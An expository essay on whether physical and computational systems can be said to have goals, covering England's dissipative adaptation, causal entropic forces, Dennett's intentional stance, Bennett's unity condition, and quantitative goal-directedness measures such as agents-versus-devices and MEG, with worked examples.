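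For the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can measure δ, because nobody has ever seen a cell turn back into broth. England reasoned that this reversal is even less likely than all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in its proteins breaking spontaneously within the 20 minutes the cell takes to divide. A single bond lasts about 600 years. In the 2012 paper, this gave a minimum of up to 85 k_BT of heat per bond. Real cells release 220 k_BT per bond, less than three times that minimum. The published version used a more cautious estimate, and its figures put the cell's entropy production at about five times the bound.

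*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives a similar relation in a different way and concludes that England's argument rests on credible physics. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also accepts the general physics but argues that the inequality doesn't constrain how fast real organisms grow and die.

Kolchinsky's main point is that δ isn't a fixed rate for each molecule, as the formula requires. A molecule that speeds up the making of its own copies must also speed up the reverse reaction, in which one copy helps take another apart. That reaction takes two molecules, so ten times as many molecules means about a hundred times as many such events. Real replicators usually decay in another way, into waste products that differ from their ingredients. England assumed that true reversal is always slower than such decay, but Kolchinsky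 replies that nothing guarantees this. With enough of one by-product in the solution, RNA can reverse at about one building block per minute, whereas ordinary decay takes about four years.

The bound is too low to constrain a bacterium in practice. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation. With this as the decay rate, the bound requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, less than half of what a single molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, provides. The cell actually produces about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times the required minimum.

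Even if every detail of England's estimate were right, it would give only the minimum energy a system must dissipate to copy itself. An airliner must burn a certain amount of fuel to cross the Atlantic, but burning fuel isn't the purpose of the flight, and burning more while parked doesn't move the plane closer to its destination. An electric heater dissipates a lot of energy and never copies itself.

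### Shapes that absorb energy and shapes that avoid it

England then made the bolder claim that Tegmark relies on. In Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder*, he describes matter that "gets spontaneously beaten into shapes that are good at absorbing work" from a changing environment. This process does not require replication or inheritance. The article gives ripples and dunes in windblown sand as examples of organised structures that dissipate energy.

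The proposed mechanism works like a ratchet. Suppose a clump of molecules has two possible shapes of equal energy, and that in changing from the first to the second it absorbs work from outside and gives it off as heat. The more heat it gives off, the less likely it is to go back by the same route. After many such changes, the clump may end up in shapes it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of work.

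The weakness is in the words "by the same route". Suppose instead that a barrier of 20 k_BT separates the two shapes, and that the outside source gives the clump 10 k_BT when it is in the first shape but nothing when it is in the second. The clump then escapes from the first shape about 22,000 times as often as from the second, so it spends nearly all its time in the second shape, where it absorbs less energy. Similarly, a person on a rolling ship might move around the deck until they found a spot where the rolling hardly threw them.

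England and his co-authors have found both outcomes in simulations. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random networks of chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations gave strong access to an outside source of energy, and found that the networks tended to reach these finely tuned combinations. The same year, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that formed and broke bonds while a periodic force shook them. Structures emerged that resonated with the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilise them. But when Hridesh Kedia, England and colleagues simulated networks of springs that could each rest at two different lengths, the networks settled into states finely tuned to absorb little energy, over a range of driving strengths. These networks also adapted to the drive, but in the opposite direction to the one Tegmark describes.

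Later work by others also suggests that organisation doesn't always depend on absorbing more energy. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) simulates small self-driven particles and selects either "energy-seeking" or "energy-avoiding" trajectories. The particles assembled directly into groups of three on the energy-avoiding trajectories, with low dissipation. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) models a structure inspired by the light-harvesting complexes in living things. Dissipative adaptation held in many conditions, but in some the best self-organisation didn't require the system to absorb the most work.

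The evidence supports a narrower claim than Tegmark's summary. Some driven systems settle into shapes that absorb energy unusually well and others into shapes that avoid absorbing it, depending on the details of the drive and the barriers. Tegmark writes that matter "strives", but England's word, "beaten", seems closer to what happens in the simulations. A structure that re-forms after a disturbance would be persistent, but so is a marble in a bowl, and nothing in these models measures how much energy a structure absorbs and corrects a shortfall. England wrote in 2012 that physics gives no grounds for attributing more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to those in the sugar it eats. He also wrote that the "self" in self-replication comes from an observer's decision about what counts as a copy.

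### Forces that depend on the future

In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a force whose effects look much more like goal-directed behaviour. Their proposal builds on ordinary entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band. The long molecules in rubber have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to shorten the band. An entropic force equals the temperature times the entropy gradient, which is how steeply the entropy rises with position.

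A causal entropic force replaces the entropy of present arrangements with the entropy of future paths:

F(X) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

Here X is the system's present state, S_c is the entropy of all the paths it could take from X over the next τ seconds, and T_c is a constant that sets the strength of the force. The system moves in whichever direction S_c rises most steeply.

For example, suppose a counter in a corridor of five squares must move one square left or right at each turn. Over two moves, it has two possible futures from an end square, three from the square next to it and four from the middle. If every future is equally likely, the entropies are ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, or about 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. A causal entropic force would therefore push the counter towards the middle, where it has the most possible futures.

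Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations produced outcomes that nobody had programmed as targets. In one, a pole hung from a cart, and the causal entropic force moved the cart so that the pole swung up and stayed balanced upright, presumably because a wider variety of motions is easy to reach from that position. Quanta Magazine describes two others. In the first, a large disk used a small disk to extract another small disk from a narrow tube, which looked like tool use. In the second, two disks in separate compartments synchronised their movements and pulled down a larger disk that both could then interact with.

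Critics soon questioned the mathematics. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, considers a system that receives random kicks at regular intervals. If the size of the kicks is the same everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. A force appears only where the available randomness varies from place to place, as it does at the ends of the corridor. For continuous time, Kappen argues that the definition depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, calls their claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

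A more basic objection is that no such force acts on real matter. The rubber band pulls because its molecules are jostling now, but the futures that start from a cart's present position haven't happened, and most of them never will. A real pole hung from a real cart stays hanging. To make it swing up, someone has to add a motor, a sensor and a computer that simulates many possible futures, estimates their entropy and works out which way to push. In the published simulations, the program that ran them did these calculations. Quanta Magazine remarks that the disks get a glimpse of the future that living things generally lack, and reports that Wissner-Gross was looking for a biologically plausible mechanism.

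*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses the causal entropic principle to model groups of agents, and treats it as an assertion about "our knowledge of a system's future path". The modeller assumes as little as possible about what an agent will do later, and from that infers what it will probably do next. This makes sense for animals, which may well prefer to keep their options open, but it gives no reason to expect a stone to behave the same way.

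### Agents that keep their options open

The idea works better when the system includes a planner, and later researchers have developed it as a theory of motivation. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set out in 2024, an agent tries to make its future as varied as possible. Its reward at each step is the entropy of its choice of action plus the entropy of what happens next, and later steps count for less. If an agent always has two equally likely actions with certain outcomes, its reward at each step is ln 2, or about 0.69. If each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, the total over an endless future is about 6.9.

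Under the maximum occupancy principle, death has zero value because no further choices follow it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies this to agents that can run out of energy. Such an agent must keep getting energy to go on choosing, even though it gets no reward for eating. The paper also extends the principle to agents that can't see everything around them and so have to act on beliefs about what is hidden.

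The maximum occupancy agent clearly has entropy as its goal. Unlike a cup of coffee, it has actions, a policy and a way of calculating which policy scores best. But its designers chose entropy as its utility function, and they could have given the same planner a different one. The second law would also hold for an agent that minimised the variety of its future and sat still.

A preference for varied futures also differs from curiosity. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two actions. READ leads to one of two places depending on a fixed fact that the agent doesn't know, so taking it reveals the fact. NOISE leads to one of two other places at random and reveals nothing. After either action, the agent can only stay where it is.

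The result of READ is certain for either value of the fact, so its outcome has zero entropy. The outcome of NOISE has an entropy of ln 2. If the agent chooses READ with probability p, its total score is the entropy of that choice plus (1 − p) ln 2, which is highest when p = 1/3. The agent therefore chooses NOISE, which is useless, twice as often as READ, which is informative. An agent that scored outcomes by its own beliefs, and thought both values of the fact equally likely, would find READ and NOISE equally uncertain and choose each half the time, so it still wouldn't prefer to learn.

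## When attributing a goal improves prediction

A planning agent whose designers made entropy its utility function has that goal because they programmed it in. Most systems have no explicitly programmed goal, so an observer can judge only from their behaviour. Many philosophers and AI researchers hold that an observer may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do. Tegmark's test is an informal version of this idea. A system passes if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause, and the coffee does. More careful versions specify the alternative that a prediction based on the goal must improve on.

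### Predicting a chess computer's next move

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could adopt any of three "stances".

- The *physical stance* uses the laws of nature and the machine's physical state. In principle, the player could trace the electrical signals through the computer until a move came out. In practice this is hopeless, but the physical stance is the only one that predicts breakdowns, such as what happens when the machine isn't plugged in.
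- The *design stance* assumes that each part does what its designers meant it to do. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions to the next move without knowing what the chips consist of. The prediction fails if a part breaks.
- The *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational agent with goals and information. The player works out the best move available to it and expects that one. The prediction fails if the program has a weakness, even when every part works.

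Dennett suggests the intentional stance for someone playing against a computer, the design stance for someone redesigning it and the physical stance for someone repairing it. The same person can switch between these stances without contradiction. He expects the intentional stance to be useful when the other two are impractical and there is reason to think the system is well designed for its ends. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, nearly anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese, without knowing anything about its brain or its training.

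In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to some systems makes their behaviour predictable, not that the systems really have them. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He also gave a more detailed account of the strategy, in which an observer attributes the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it has been in a position to find out, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. The observer then works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

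*True Believers* applies the intentional strategy, which predicts a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This was useful advice for protecting a water pump. But the strategy yields only one kind of prediction about lightning, so lightning doesn't seem to meet Dennett's requirement that a believer's behavior be "voluminously" predictable.

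A mechanic who finds a broken wire in a heat-seeking missile takes the physical stance, an engineer who knows its steering rule takes the design stance, and a pilot who expects it to follow each turn takes the intentional stance. The intentional stance alone doesn't predict that the missile will chase a flare, because a rational agent that wanted to hit an aircraft would ignore one. The pilot also has to know that the missile can't tell flares from engines, which comes from knowing its design.

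Cooling coffee is a weaker case for attributing a goal, because an everyday physical rule predicts the outcome just as well. Dennett's physical stance includes such rules as well as calculations about molecules. One of his examples is a cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Similarly, the rule "hot drinks cool to the temperature of the room" already predicts where the coffee will end up. Tegmark's test favours the goal because it compares the end state with the motion of every molecule, rather than with this simpler rule.

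### Working backwards from the end

Attributing a goal to a system can improve prediction because an observer sometimes knows more about where the system will end up than about how it works. This is true even though an outcome that hasn't happened yet can't cause anything now.

Suppose a station has two platforms 500 metres apart, and a certain passenger is nearly always on her train's platform by 8:00. She never walks faster than 1.5 metres per second. An observer who knew nothing about minds could work backwards from these facts and infer that at 7:58 she will be within 180 metres of her platform, and so closer to it than to the other.

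Now suppose that at 7:55 the railway moves her train from platform 1 to platform 9, and the loudspeakers fail. No sound or light from the change has reached her, so she must walk to platform 1, exactly as she would have done without it. The old pattern wrongly suggests that she will head for platform 9. To predict her route correctly, the observer needs both the outcome she usually achieves and an imaginary situation in which the train still leaves from platform 1 and her present route would achieve that outcome. The outcome plays the part of a desire, and the imaginary situation that of a belief.

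Cooling coffee fits the same pattern. If a heater is going to come on in an hour, the coffee still cools towards the room's present temperature, as if it believed the room would stay cold. But its rate of cooling can be calculated from the present difference in temperature, without reasoning backwards from the outcome. Calculating the passenger's behaviour forwards would mean simulating her brain. Physical circumstances therefore favour talk of beliefs and goals when the outcome is regular, the limits on how the system can reach it are known, and the mechanism is hard to follow forwards.

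### Bennett's unity condition

What counts as "hard to follow" depends on the observer. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) wanted a less observer-dependent justification for attributing goals. He asked why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its goals when a chemical explanation would draw on wider and deeper principles and could be more precise. One answer is that people often don't know the chemistry, but this makes explaining by goals a stopgap. Another is that people may describe things however they like, and Bennett thought much of Dennett's writing sounded like this.

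His own answer is that a goal can group together events that no single mechanism groups together. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, calls this the unity condition. A system really has goals and thoughts only if

- some class of its responses falls under a single account of the form "it did what it thought would get G", and
- no single mechanical generalisation covers that same class.

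An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still in response to something it sees, smells or hears. The muscles and senses involved vary, but each signal is evidence that some movement will bring food, and the animal makes that movement. Someone who has noticed this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even without knowing how it will do so. This would be very hard to predict from the animal's muscles and nerves.

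Saying that a thermostat tries to keep a room at 20 °C does not improve prediction, because one rule for when its switch opens and closes covers everything the goal was meant to explain. Bennett concludes that the goal description is false, not just unnecessary. He expects most people to react similarly to a chameleon, which looks like it is hunting when it catches flies with its tongue. He thinks thoughtful people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if biologists found one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement.

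Donald Davidson objected to Bennett's condition, which he took to mean that an animal could lose its goals when someone discovered its mechanism. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke thought it wrong to deny goals to a creature just because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that the creature does meet the condition if it makes one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of clue. If it makes that movement in response to only one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal.

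Bennett then noticed a gap in his own account. If Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, they might happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. It would then be true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this would give no reason to expect him to hate the next one he visits. An animal might likewise happen to contain many separate mechanisms that each bring it food. Its "goal" would then summarise its past behaviour without predicting anything new. A goal explains behaviour only if something makes the collection of mechanisms more than a coincidence. Natural selection can do this. If the mechanisms survived because they brought food, others that bring food have probably survived too. A designer or an ability to learn can also make the collection more than a coincidence.

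The simple heat-seeking missile meets this second requirement, since its designers had a purpose in mind. But it seems to fail the unity condition, because one formula covers all its steering and Bennett explicitly treats a rule with a few adjustable numbers as a single mechanism. On his account, then, Tegmark's favourite example is in the same category as the thermostat. Bennett allows for degrees, so a missile that could find an aircraft by heat, radar or a stored flight plan, and switch when one failed, would come closer to meeting the condition.

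Bennett's standard is demanding, partly because he asks about thoughts and wants, whereas Tegmark wants a sense of "goal" that applies even to a mousetrap. Its weak point is that it relies on counting mechanisms, and in one sense the hunting animal also follows a single rule, the laws of physics applied to its body. Bennett avoids this problem by counting kinds of sensory input and kinds of movement, but he doesn't say how similar two inputs must be to count as the same kind. Researchers who wanted a numerical measure had to make such choices explicit.

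### Every behaviour maximises something

Attempts to measure goal-directedness face a triviality problem, because if having a goal means maximising some utility function, everything has a goal. For anything a system does, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else, and the system maximises that function. A stone that falls off a cliff maximises the function that gives 1 to its exact trajectory, and a clock that breaks at midnight maximises the function that gives 1 to breaking at midnight.

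A utility function that rewards only one exact sequence of moves does not help predict behaviour. Suppose something moves ten times, each time going up, down, left or right. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so it takes 20 bits to specify one. There is one such utility function for each sequence, so specifying the function also takes 20 bits, and nobody could have chosen the right one before seeing the behaviour. But if there are only four places the thing might be trying to reach, it takes 2 bits to specify one, and knowing which one may be enough to predict all ten moves.

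MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure must avoid the trivial result. It can penalise complicated utility functions, or it can consider only functions of certain variables, such as where the system ends up, and exclude functions of the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes Dennett's comparison quantitative. It defines a "device" as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" as something that chooses its outputs to maximise a utility function, perhaps with mistakes. Every physical system fits both descriptions, so the paper calculates how probable each one is, given what the system has done.

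Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration. Let M_g be the same for all the agents. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They begin with some of Dennett's examples. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Bennett would choose the mechanistic description in such a tie. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A description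 of its mechanism is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

AlphaGo would probably meet Bennett's criterion as well. The positions in which a given kind of move is good share no simple visual feature, and AlphaGo's good moves share little except that they tend to lead to wins.

#### Ten steps towards a balloon

Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time in any of four directions. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best action at each step with probability 1 − ε, where every error rate ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If it is a device, it reacts only to what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved, though it can also make errors. Six kinds of square and four directions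 give 24 such contexts and about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, each of which is the only best step towards the red balloon and a bad step towards the other three. The agent hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/4 that red is the goal. Given that goal, it assigns the first step a probability of 1/2, because the error rate is unknown. Each success makes a low error rate more likely, so the probabilities of the next steps rise to 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. The product of all ten probabilities is 1/11. The other goals contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

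If all ten steps repeat one action in one context, the device hypothesis also learns quickly. It predicts the first step with probability 1/4, the second with 2/5, the third with 3/6 and the tenth with 10/13. These multiply to 1/286, so

P(agent) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

If the triangle is in a new context at every step, then under the device hypothesis earlier steps don't help predict later ones. Each step therefore has probability 1/4, so M_d is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The probability of "agent" is then about 0.99996.

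The second result captures something close to Bennett's condition. The ten steps have no context in common, but they all lead to the red balloon. The first result is more doubtful. Something that moves in a straight line and has a balloon in its path hardly needs a goal, yet it scores 0.87. This is because the observer has to learn the probabilities of four separate actions under the device hypothesis, but only one error rate under the agent hypothesis. If the observer instead assumed that a device in this context had one favourite action and one error rate, M_d would also be about 1/44 and the probability of "agent" would be 0.5, so the whole difference comes from the observer's starting assumptions.

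#### What the triangle's paths showed

| Path | More probable description | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

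The inefficient path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A device that reacted only to the square ahead would have been unlikely to reach it.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. A single fixed goal explained this badly, and the device hypothesis did better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis became far more probable. Allowing changes seems right for people, who often change their minds, but an agent that could change its goal at every step would fit any behaviour. The paper's formula avoids this by penalising each change.

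The wall-following result needs a caveat because the only goals that the agent hypothesis included were the four balloons, and the triangle clearly wasn't pursuing any of them. One might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the calculation never compared that goal with the rule "turn at walls".

The method can also favor a hypothesis that predicts worse than random guessing, because Orseau and colleagues assume that every path comes from either a device or an agent. For the 100 steps of the random path, the device hypothesis gave a probability of e^−141.6 and the agent hypothesis gave e^−144.1, so the method favored the device. Guessing each of the four directions with probability 1/4 would have given e^−138.6, which is higher than either.

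#### An observer with unlimited computing power

In the grid, Orseau and colleagues chose the devices and goals by hand. They also consider an ideal observer who weighs every rule that a computer could follow, giving a rule whose description takes ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. This removes much of the arbitrariness but creates a new problem. A planner with a goal is a program that turns inputs into outputs, so it also counts as a device, and describing it as one takes only the extra bits needed to specify the planner. The agent hypothesis can therefore never become more probable than the device hypothesis by more than a fixed factor, however long the observer watches.

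To correct this, they suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything might then start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain only a limited advantage from thinking about goals. Much of the advantage for real observers comes from the limits on what they can compute.

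### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they compare predictions based on a goal with predictions based on random choice, rather than on a mechanism. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it picks every action with equal probability.

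To use a utility function for prediction, one needs to know what behaviour it implies. A perfect maximiser would be too strict a model, since it would give zero probability to any mistake. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every average level of utility that a policy could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a whole range of predictions, from an incompetent pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. In the simplest case, with a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to

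exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β measures competence. If β is zero, the prediction is random choice, and as β grows the best action becomes certain.

The definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π\*(D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

- π is the policy that the system really follows, and E_π is the average over what happens when it follows that policy.
- D stands for each decision in turn, and n_D is the number of options in that decision.
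- π\*(D) is the probability that one of the predicted policies gives to the option the system takes, in the situation it is in.
- The maximum picks the level of competence that predicts best.

#### A mouse and some cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and can see whether there is cheese to its left or its right. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Suppose that getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese a probability of exactly 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then

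0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Choosing between two directions at random gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that goes to it with probability 0.6 scores only 0.02.

Taking the maximum over levels of competence matters because an observer who expected the first mouse to reach the cheese 99% of the time would average −0.93, worse than random guessing, even though the mouse clearly prefers the cheese.

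MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence a system's behaviour gives for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten independent choices by the 0.8 mouse typically favour the goal-directed policy by about 7 to 1, and ten by the perfect mouse favour it by 1,024 to 1.

#### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties that they think such a measure should have.

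Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. Simpler methods lack this property. For example, if β were fixed at 1, the predicted chance that the mouse goes to the cheese would be 88% with utilities of ±1 and 98% with utilities of ±2. Doubling the utilities would therefore make a mouse that always goes to the cheese seem more goal-directed.

MEG is never below zero, and it is exactly zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options for each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give policies like the mouse's a negative score, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

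A system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a utility function is zero if nothing the system does can affect that function's value. For example, a sunflower that turned with the sun all day would not count as trying to move the sun, because its turning has no effect on the sun's position.

MEG can also be extended to cases in which nobody knows the utility function. The observer chooses target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. According to one theorem about this version, if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. A missile's fin movements affect the chance of a hit only through the missile's path relative to the aircraft. So the missile must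 score at least as high for some goal about that path as for the goal of hitting the aircraft, and its behaviour alone can't show that the hit is its "real" goal.

#### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, which is worth 10 points. The squares between them along the top edge are a cliff, worth −10 each, and all remaining squares are worth −1. Wind pushes the agent an extra square up with probability 0.3.

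The first experiment made the policies more random by raising the share of exploratory moves from 10% to 90%. MEG fell towards zero, both for the real scoring rule and for the best-fitting utility function found by search, so a nearly random policy didn't look goal-directed towards anything.

In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the task became easier as the goal grew from one square to four. MEG for the real scoring rule fell, because when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. But when MacDermott and colleagues searched for the best-fitting utility function, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the *nearest* goal squares. The agent therefore looked strongly directed at those squares in particular, which shows that the highest-scoring goal can be narrower than the one the designer specified.

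#### Limits of the measure

Computing MEG requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, so a recording of its behaviour is not enough. The calculation may be impractical in large environments, and the published experiments are small. When the utility function is unknown, the search over possible functions may miss the best one and then gives only a lower bound on MEG.

More fundamentally, the score depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and the triviality problem returns. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. Dividing a variable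 into more or fewer categories can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the *evidence* for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

MEG also depends on which parts of its environment a system visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts and get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar conditions may also fail to predict it in new ones. For example, "hit the aircraft" stops predicting a simple missile's behaviour once the pilot releases a flare. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a system's internal workings could eventually solve some of these problems, but they say these methods are still at an early stage.

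Because MEG compares a goal only with random choice, a high score doesn't show that the goal predicts better than the mechanism. A marble placed on the left or right side of a bowl always rolls towards the bottom. If we treat the direction it rolls as its decision, it gets the same 0.69 as the perfect mouse, even though gravity and the shape of the bowl predict that direction just as well. Orseau and colleagues do compare the goal with a mechanism, but not with random choice.

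### Scoring the urn

In the Ehrenfest urn, someone repeatedly draws one of 100 numbered molecules at random and moves it to the other half of the box. If the decision is which molecule to move, each of the 100 options has a probability of 1/100 whatever the state of the urn. MEG measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts decisions, and this policy is uniformly random, so its MEG is zero for every utility function, including entropy.

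To see why, suppose 80 molecules are on the left, and an observer who thinks that the urn wants more entropy predicts that the next molecule will come from the left with probability 0.9. The real probability is 0.8. Compared with supposing that the urn picks molecules at random, the observer's average score changes by

0.8 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.04.

Attributing the goal makes the prediction slightly worse. The only way to avoid this is to set β to zero, which means ignoring the goal. Saying "it wants to maximise entropy" therefore adds nothing to "it moves molecules at random", even though the entropy will almost certainly rise.

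The result changes if the observer describes the decision differently. Suppose there are only two options, moving a molecule to the right or moving one to the left. With 80 molecules on the left, the urn makes the entropy-raising move to the right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. Its MEG for entropy on this draw is 0.19, the same as that of the mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five. The MEG falls to 0.02 with 60 molecules on the left and to zero with 50, so the urn appears goal-directed early in its run but not later, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

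The high score comes from MEG's default baseline, which makes all options equally likely, so the choice of options determines what counts as chance. With two options, the baseline gives a molecule the same chance of coming from the right, which has 20 molecules, as from the left, which has 80. That is a strange default for anyone who knows these numbers. If the baseline weighted each side by its share of the molecules, the urn would score zero again.

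This is a good reason to prefer the 100-option description of the urn, but describing a system this way can hide a goal. Imagine that a mouse's brain chose its direction by picking one of 100 nerve cells at random, and that 80 of those cells always pointed towards the cheese, wherever it was. If the observer treated the choice of cell as the decision, the mouse's policy would be uniformly random and its MEG would be zero, although it would get the cheese 80% of the time. That choice of variables leaves out the way the cells pointed, which is where the mouse's preference would lie.

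## Whether the goal belongs to the system or to the description

The Ehrenfest urn appears to aim at higher entropy if an observer describes it as having two options per draw, and at nothing if the observer describes it as having a hundred. The urn does the same thing either way, so this goal comes at least partly from the description. To find out whether all goals are like this, it helps to interfere with systems as well as watch them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that does this. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and calls such a change counterfactual adaptation.

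A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails. It stops the water as well as any plug would, but it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on this one under the name "functional agency".

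### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the test using the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1.

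If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. Either it goes right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it slips left and the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left.

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has three variables, each affecting the next: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for position is the 0.75, and the one for getting the cheese is the 0.9. The one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, which applies to every trial.

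An experimenter can now alter one mechanism variable and see whether the decision rule changes. There are two obvious ways to do this:

- Move the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. Choosing left now succeeds with probability 0.70.
- Make the ice worse, so that the mouse reaches its chosen square only a quarter of the time. With the cheese still usually on the right, the mouse should now choose left in order to slip right, which again succeeds with probability 0.70.

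A mouse that wants the cheese and has enough trials to notice the change will switch to choosing left in both cases. In the diagram, this adds arrows from the mechanisms of position and cheese to the mechanism of the choice. These arrows point from later events in a trial to an earlier one, as in a teleological explanation. The mouse learns from previous trials, so nothing travels back in time.

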